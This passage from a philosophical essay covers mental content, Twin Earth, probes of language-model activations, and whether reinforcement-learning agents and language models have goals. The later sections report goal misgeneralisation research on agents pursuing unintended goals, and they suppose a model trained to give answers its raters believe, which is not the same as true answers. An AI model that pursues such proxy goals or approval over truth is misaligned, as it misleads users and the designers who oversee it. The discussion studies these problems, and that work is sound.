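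But Egan also rejects the argument from what the twins do. She imagines a company that sells two identical answering machines. One, designed for single people, answers the phone with "I love you". The Isle of View Hotel buys the other, and its callers hear "Isle of View". The machines make the same sounds but give different messages because of where they are, not because of anything inside them. Oscar and his counterpart might likewise make different requests without any difference in their minds.

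So the first step of Stich's argument isn't a general rule of science, but the twins' different requests don't refute it. Egan thinks whether psychologists can ignore the surroundings depends on what they are trying to explain. A psychologist explaining the mechanism behind some ability will probably ignore them, but a social psychologist studying how people behave in a particular setting probably can't.

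### Fodor's narrow content

Fodor accepted that replicas should count as alike in psychology, but he wanted psychologists to keep the concept of belief. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, quotes Fodor's remark that he was "prepared to give Stich everything except what he wants". In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that a belief has a narrow content, which replicas share, as well as its ordinary content.

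On this proposal, a narrow content is a function in the mathematical sense. Its input is a thinker's surroundings and its output is an ordinary content:

**ordinary content = N(surroundings)**

Oscar and his counterpart have the same N, but it gives different results on the two planets. Here is how it works for the belief that each expresses by saying "Lizards dissolve in water":

| Thinker | Where he learned "water" | Narrow content | What his "water" applies to | His belief about lizards |
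|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar at home | Earth | N | H2O | False |
| Oscar's counterpart at home | Twin Earth | N | XYZ | True |
| Oscar on a visit to Twin Earth | Earth | N | H2O | False |

The last row accounts for Burge's example of the traveller, whose word "water" keeps its reference when he goes abroad. The input to N therefore has to be the surroundings in which a thinker acquired the word, not the ones he is in now.

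Brian Loar has an example, which Egan discusses, suggesting that we sometimes explain people's actions without referring to their surroundings. We find a diary that might come from Earth or Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the diarist stayed out of the sea without knowing which liquid was in it. If we insisted on different explanations for an Earthling and a Twin Earthling, we would miss what they have in common. The diary is good evidence that twins share something useful to psychology, but what they share may not be a kind of content.

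If we take away everything in a belief that depends on surroundings, what remains has no truth value and isn't about any particular liquid. Stich already thought in 1978 that this was more than enough reason to deny that what remains is a belief. Fodor could answer that the sentence "It is raining here" has a meaning even though it isn't true or false until someone uses it somewhere.

A more serious problem is that functions of this kind are very easy to find. Dennett's drinks machine has a state that stands for quarters in America and quarter-balboas in Panama. A function from countries to coins could describes this state, although the machine has no beliefs. So even if narrow content captures what two believers share, having a state that fits such a function doesn't make something a believer.

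Narrow content is also hard to put into words. If we report that Oscar believes that water is wet, we have given the ordinary content of his belief. Some critics conclude that narrow content isn't really content. Stich thinks we can find ways to express it, for example as whatever Oscar's belief that water is wet has in common with his counterpart's. His main objection is that psychologists who classified mental states by narrow content couldn't state many of the generalisations they need. His argument assumes, as Fodor did, that the mind is a kind of computer.

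### Computation without content

Egan (1999, *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*) also treats the mind as a computer, but she thinks psychologists don't need narrow content. As in her reading of Marr, she identifies the mind's states by the calculation being performed, so a computational theory already treats duplicates alike, whether or not they share any content.

Content comes from an *interpretation function*, which pairs a device's physical states with things in some domain. Suppose an adding machine goes from states p and q to state r. We can interpret it as adding two and three if

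**I(p) = 2, I(q) = 3 and I(r) = 5**

and if the same scheme works for its other states. The machine would go through the same states even if nobody had ever paired them with numbers.

More than one interpretation may fit the same calculation. The states of someone's visual system might happen to match the movements of the stock market, or plausible moves in a game of chess. Egan isn't worried by this, because we want to explain how people see, and the stock market has no causal connection with the visual system. But then the calculation alone doesn't determine the interpretation, and we choose it partly by what we want to explain and partly by what the system is connected to.

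If a human visual system appeared by random mutation in a world where its states did not vary with the depth or slope of surfaces, we might be unable to say what those states represented, if anything. But psychologists want to know how people see depth and slope on Earth, so Egan expects them to ascribe ordinary contents to perceptual states, and duplicates in different surroundings need not share those contents.

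Burge appealed to Marr in objecting that theories of vision refer to the environment throughout. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, replies that a theory can do this without being externalist. A theory that identified mental states with brain states, for example, would have to treat physical duplicates alike, but it could still mention that people see accurately in good light and not in total darkness. To show that a theory is externalist, we have to show that it would assign different mental states to duplicates in different surroundings.

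### Between internalism and externalism

One can agree with Burge about water and still accept the weaker supervenience claim, that a creature's physical make-up settles whether it has any beliefs. On this view, Davidson is right that Swampman can't mean house by "house" but wrong that he has no thoughts. Someone who holds this view has to explain why surroundings can change what a belief is about but can never affect whether a creature has beliefs at all.

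Another compromise is to be an internalist about some thoughts and an externalist about others. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if a twin could use it to refer to something different, even when the speaker isn't relying on how other people use it. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero", "and" and "friend" don't seem to be. If he is right, we might need to know about a thinker's surroundings to tell that she is thinking about water, but not to tell that she is thinking about zero.

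Fisher's driver and saxophonist are a problem for this compromise. At the moment the insides of their heads match, one of them might be thinking about zero while the other isn't. Chalmers responds by requiring duplicates to share their *local dispositions* too, meaning their tendencies to go from one internal state to another. Paula's and Edna's brains are about to go into different states, because a pulse of radiation will reach only Paula's. For language models, this means comparing whole running systems, including the table that turns words into numbers, instead of the files of weights alone.

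### What a probe can measure

*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski 2024) criticises research that judges a model only by its behaviour, and argues that researchers should also examine its weights and internal activations. Block's lookup table is a good reason to agree, because nobody could distinguish it from a thinker by its answers. But the twin language models, which have the same weights but histories involving different liquids, show that some questions about content would remain even after a perfect inspection.

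Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", which means building a system that lists a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as it works. One place to start is with probes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that is reading a story represents the cup in the story as containing water. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model's activations be just two numbers, a = (2, −1). The probe multiplies them by weights it has learned, w = (1.5, 0.5), adds a constant b = −1, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

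**w·a + b = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5**

**reading = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82**

The twin model has the same activations, so the same probe gives 0.82 there too. A more complicated probe wouldn't help distinguish the two models, because any fixed calculation gives the same result for the same numbers. If a classifier had to label equal numbers of activations from the two planets by origin, it would be right only half the time on average.

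The word "water" in the researcher's report comes from the labels used to train the probe. Chalmers points out that researchers need to know the *ground truth*, that is, whether the statement is true in each training example. A researcher on Earth would label the stories in which the cup contains water. Her counterpart would label the stories in which it contains twater, which are word for word the same, so they would end up with identical probes and give them different names.

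The same thing can happen on a single planet. In the earlier example, two copies of one model, one at the bookshop in Leeds and one at the clinic in Lisbon, both output "Juniper's disk is full". If their activations match, a probe trained to detect true statements must give the same reading for both. But only the clinic's disk is full, so such a probe can at best detect what a model takes to be true.

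### Changing the activations

A probe may pick up a pattern that the model never uses. Researchers can check by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Chalmers describes research by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Their probes detected from the activations whether a particular square held a black piece. When the researchers replaced the pattern for a black piece with the pattern for a white one, the network made moves better suited to a white piece.

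The experiment is much better evidence of something like a belief than the probe's success alone, because it shows that the pattern guides what the network does, but it doesn't show that the pattern is about a board game. Suppose two gangs took city blocks from each other by the same rules, and someone recorded their moves in the same notation. Training on identical records could produce an identical network, and the same experiment would work on it.

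Inspection can also reveal differences between beliefs that we would ordinarily report in the same words. In another of Loar's examples, Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. On a trip to Paris he hears about "arthrite", doesn't realise it is the French word for arthritis, and decides that he has that too. We would report both beliefs by saying he thinks he has arthritis in his ankles. But only the one he would express in English combines with his belief that people with arthritis should take aspirin.

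Language models can have similar divisions. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But Chalmers reports that it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Models also seemed to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. We can find such gaps without knowing anything about a model's surroundings, and they matter to whether the model has one belief, two, or only a habit of putting certain words together.

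### Supplying the surroundings

Chalmers accepts that externalism would make it harder to read a model's attitudes from its internal states, and he suggests three responses. Researchers could also use facts about the environment, though they may not know in advance which facts matter. They could report only narrow content. Or they could use environmental facts where they have them and otherwise replace a word like "water" with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here".

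He thinks such descriptions usually explain almost as much as the original words. That seems right about the diary, since a belief that the liquid around here is rough is reason enough not to swim. It is less convincing about trees. Putnam had the same idea of elms as of beeches, so his beliefs about the two might be indistinguishable in a log made up of descriptions. We could write "the tree that people around here call an elm" instead, but that would credit him with a thought about a word, when his thought was about a tree.

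We also can't tell from a description whether a belief is true until we know where "here" is. If a log reads "the server around here called Juniper has a full disk", someone still has to find out whether the copy was working for the bookshop or the clinic, which the firms' records would show but the weights don't. For "water", the missing fact is which liquid the writers of the training text drank, and every researcher on Earth already knows that. In practice, the limits of inspection therefore matter more for names like "Juniper" than for "water", the famous Twin Earth example.

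Whether the model has any beliefs is harder to settle, because that requires a theory of what makes something a believer and, if the theory is historical, facts about the model's past. To let research continue in the meantime, Chalmers proposes *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. A log of such states could help engineers predict what a model will do, whether or not it believes anything.

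## Whether duplicates must want the same things

Oscar wants some water. His duplicate on Twin Earth wants what he also calls "water". If Burge is right about belief, the two men want different liquids. Oscar's desire is satisfied only if he gets H2O, and his duplicate's only if he gets XYZ. If someone secretly gives Oscar XYZ, it will quench his thirst, but he won't have got what he wanted.

Oscar and his counterpart probably both wanted to stop being thirsty, and one could object that this was all they wanted. The difference between duplicates' desires is clearer when someone cares which substance they get. Suppose Ruth, the boatbuilder, orders an aluminium mast because she has promised a customer aluminium. If the merchant sends the light metal from her counterpart's planet, she hasn't got what she wanted, even if nobody ever finds out. The same delivery would have satisfied her counterpart's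 desire.

### Referring to water without wanting any

Suppose someone asks each of the twin language models to write a line for a man lost in the desert, and both output "All I want is water". Perhaps "water" refers to H2O in one output and XYZ in the other. But neither model does anything to get either liquid, and only the man in the story wants a drink. So we can settle what a system's words refer to and still not know whether it wants anything.

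Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the view that desires are dispositions to act. The disposition has to be fairly stable, so a man who wants coffee and finds no café round the corner will probably try another street.

### Two designers and one coin

Suppose Ana and Ben each train an agent to play a game. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and sees a picture of the whole corridor. During training, a coin always lies on square 5. Ana's program gives a reward of 1 when the agent touches the coin, and Ben's gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the right-hand end. Every other move earns 0, and the game ends when the agent gets its reward.

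Both designers use Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, which is training by rewards. The program estimates how much reward will follow from each possible move. Write Q for an estimate, R for the reward just received, and γ for a number that makes later rewards count for less. After each move, the program calculates

**error = R + γ × Q(best next move) − Q(move just made)**

and changes its estimate for the move just made by some fraction of the error. Let γ be 0.9, let the fraction be a half, and let every estimate start at 0. The first time the agent moves from square 4 to square 5, R is 1 and the game ends, so the error is 1 and the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. In the next game, moving from square 3 to square 4 earns nothing, but the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0 = 0.45, and the estimate for that move rises to 0.225. Credit for the reward passes back to the moves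 that led to it.

The designers' choices affect this calculation only through R, which has the same value after every move in both runs. If a neural network produces the estimates and both runs start from the same seed, the two networks end with identical weights.

Now Ana and Ben each move the coin to square 1. The agents' networks are identical and receive the same picture, so the agents do the same thing. Suppose both go right. Ana's agent scores 0 and Ben's scores 1. What does each agent want?

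Putnam's twins lived among different liquids, but these agents are internally identical and have also had the same surroundings. They found the same coins in the same places and received the same rewards at the same times. They differ only in what their designers intended and in what the designers' programs would have rewarded if the coin had been somewhere else.

### Goals that come from training

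On one theory, a system's goals come from its training. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that nothing can have a goal without a particular kind of history of learning or selection. He starts from Fred Dretske's account of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Red pellets put the bird's visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske held that this was enough for the bird's thought to govern its pecking, which makes the pecking an action.

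Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, would pass this test too. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern in the network, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training corrects each label separately, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of something later. A Q-learning agent can learn to do this, as it does when it learns to move from square 3 to square 4. Butlin therefore counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not systems like AlexNet.

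By this test, both Ana's agent and Ben's have goals, but it is hard to say which. If only the actual events of training matter, every rewarded move reached both the coin and the end of the corridor, so nothing in the agents' history favours one goal over the other. If it also matters what the programs would have rewarded, Ana's agent's goal is to touch the coin and Ben's agent's goal is to reach the end. But then we have to say that Ana's agent wants the coin and walks away from it, although it is in plain view and nothing is in the way. The supposed difference in goals has never affected what either agent does.

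Other accounts base agency on what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can model the results of different possible actions. Butlin (2023) argued that reinforcement learners that search ahead with such a model may even act for reasons. A chance duplicate of one of these systems would have the same abilities, so on this approach it could be an agent without any history. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, include action grounded in beliefs and desires among their three criteria for agency. By their definition, we would have to know whether Ana's agent wants anything before calling it an agent.

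### What the designers had in mind

Things don't generally want what their makers intend, so we can't conclude that Ana's agent wants the coin because Ana built it to get coins, or that Ben's wants to reach the end because Ben built it for that. Going by the makers' intentions would give a definite answer even if nobody ever moved the coin, but that answer could be wrong. A doorstop doesn't want to hold the door open, and parents who bring up their daughter to be a doctor may find that she wants to be a sailor.

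Suppose someone mixes up the two files. On this theory, one file still holds an agent that wants coins, but no test could show which. Ana could use either file and would be disappointed by both. Her intention explains why she is right to call the result a failure, but it doesn't follow that the agent wanted to succeed. Similarly, the owners' purposes explain why Dennett's drinks machine makes a mistake when it accepts a slug.

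Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. By this definition, Ana's agent misgeneralises and Ben's doesn't, although the two are identical. Whether the term applies depends on the designer's intention as well as the agent's behaviour, so it can apply to one duplicate but not the other even if both want the same thing.

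### What the agents would do

If desires are dispositions to act, the two agents must want the same thing, since they would do the same thing in any situation. They both went right, so they might want to reach the end, to touch the end wall, or just to keep moving right. They might even want the coin and believe that it is always at the right-hand end.

Researchers have tried to distinguish between such possibilities in real agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and skilfully made their way to the right-hand end.

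These agents had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. This is awkward for a dispositional theory, because the agent's moves suggest that it wants to go right, while its own estimates favour stopping at the wall. A smoker can also rate quitting above smoking and still smoke, but we have other evidence about what the smoker wants. The agent's constant movement to the right could be just a habit.

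The experiments also count against the idea that the agents wanted the coin but were wrong about where it was. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. If the agents had wanted the coin, seeing it should have affected that estimate.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it wants the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent moved past the coin without seeking it out.

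Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test of whether an agent has a goal at all. Write τ for the path it takes:

**P(τ if it is pursuing some goal) > P(τ if it is following an arbitrary rule)**

Researchers used simulated paths through a small grid to compare two hypotheses, that an agent was pursuing a goal and that it was following a rule. When an agent reliably went to the place where its goal used to be, its path was millions of times more probable under the goal hypothesis. When an agent had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the rule hypothesis did better. The test can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing a goal even when the goal is the wrong one. However, the result depends on which goals and rules the researchers consider and how likely they take each to be, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

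### When training tells two goals apart

If Ana had sometimes put the coin elsewhere during training, her rewards would have differed from Ben's and the two networks would no longer have been duplicates. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at pursuing the coin when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level then succeeded with coins anywhere.

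Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a very small amount of variety may not be enough. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level in a thousand, and the mouse can earn at most 1 per level, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per level on average, so training exerts little pressure to correct it. In their experiments, ordinary training on this game still produced mice that headed for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of levels.

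They compared this with methods that concentrate on the levels where an agent has the most *regret*:

**regret = best possible score − score obtained**

On the same game, all of these methods taught the mouse to find the cheese, even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1 per cent of levels. They weren't completely reliable, and one of them did worse than ordinary training on a harder game with keys and chests.

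An agent that goes right when the coin is on the left has a regret of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. If both designers used such a method and it could try levels with the coin on the left, it would give Ana's agent extra training on those levels, but not Ben's.

But no training covers every situation, so some different goals will always fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places in a maze. When they then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. A designer who wanted it to seek yellow things could have given it exactly the same training as one who wanted it to seek diagonal lines.

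### Do language models want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think almost every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of the two.

They argue that models have internal representations because models meet the conditions set by five kinds of theory. The first requires internal states to carry information, and the second requires those states to affect what the system does. The Othello experiment is evidence of both. The network had trained only on lists of moves, but the probes were wrong about a square only 1.7 per cent of the time. In other research, a version of Claude activated features for rhyming words before it wrote the line of a poem that led to them.

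A third condition is that a system's representations support sensible reasoning. One network learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorised the examples, then developed a general method that worked on new sums. A fourth is that the representations are structured like the things they represent. After seeing numerical codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could work out how to code shades of blue, which suggests it had learned how colours relate to each other. The last condition is a history of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein think training provides.

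Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Some researchers think the Othello network relies on thousands of separate rules of thumb, and models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to some degree, though Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet them much better.

Representations alone wouldn't show that a model wants anything. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person who could act only through text could still have desires, so producing only text doesn't show that a chatbot can't act. They also discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues in which models played games such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's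 offers didn't change. But ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder after it had made offers.

Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can reason strategically about other players. But this is weak evidence of desire, because it shows only that earlier parts of a game can affect later choices. We would learn more by changing the rules so that a model's usual strategy no longer worked, then seeing whether the model found another way to the same result.

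### Models that work on long tasks

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they can break a large job into parts, write code in several files, test it, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to finish the job and believes that a certain file contains an error.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The agent's goal comes from a user's instructions, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions instead of a unified set of goals. The first two reasons don't seem very strong. An employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her, and a man who will remember nothing tomorrow can still want his lunch today. The third is more serious, because an agent with a collection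 of unrelated tendencies may not want anything in particular.

Some consider models' sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess with one person wants to win, while an agent writing a poem for someone else has no interest in chess. On this view, twin cases about desire could be common. If engineers at the bookshop in Leeds and the clinic in Lisbon both typed "Keep Juniper running", their copies of the model might want different servers to keep running.

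The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, behind its varied behaviour. This leads back to Ana and Ben. Suppose one company rewards its model for true answers and another rewards its model for answers that its raters believe. If the raters made no mistakes during training, the two models would receive the same rewards and could end up with the same weights. To find out which goal better describes the models' behaviour, the companies would have to ask them questions that the raters would get wrong.

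Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have dispositions stable enough for beliefs and desires. They suggest testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when researchers vary the prompt. They also think the question will be easier to answer if having a desire depends on the role of a model's internal representations, because researchers can inspect these representations directly.
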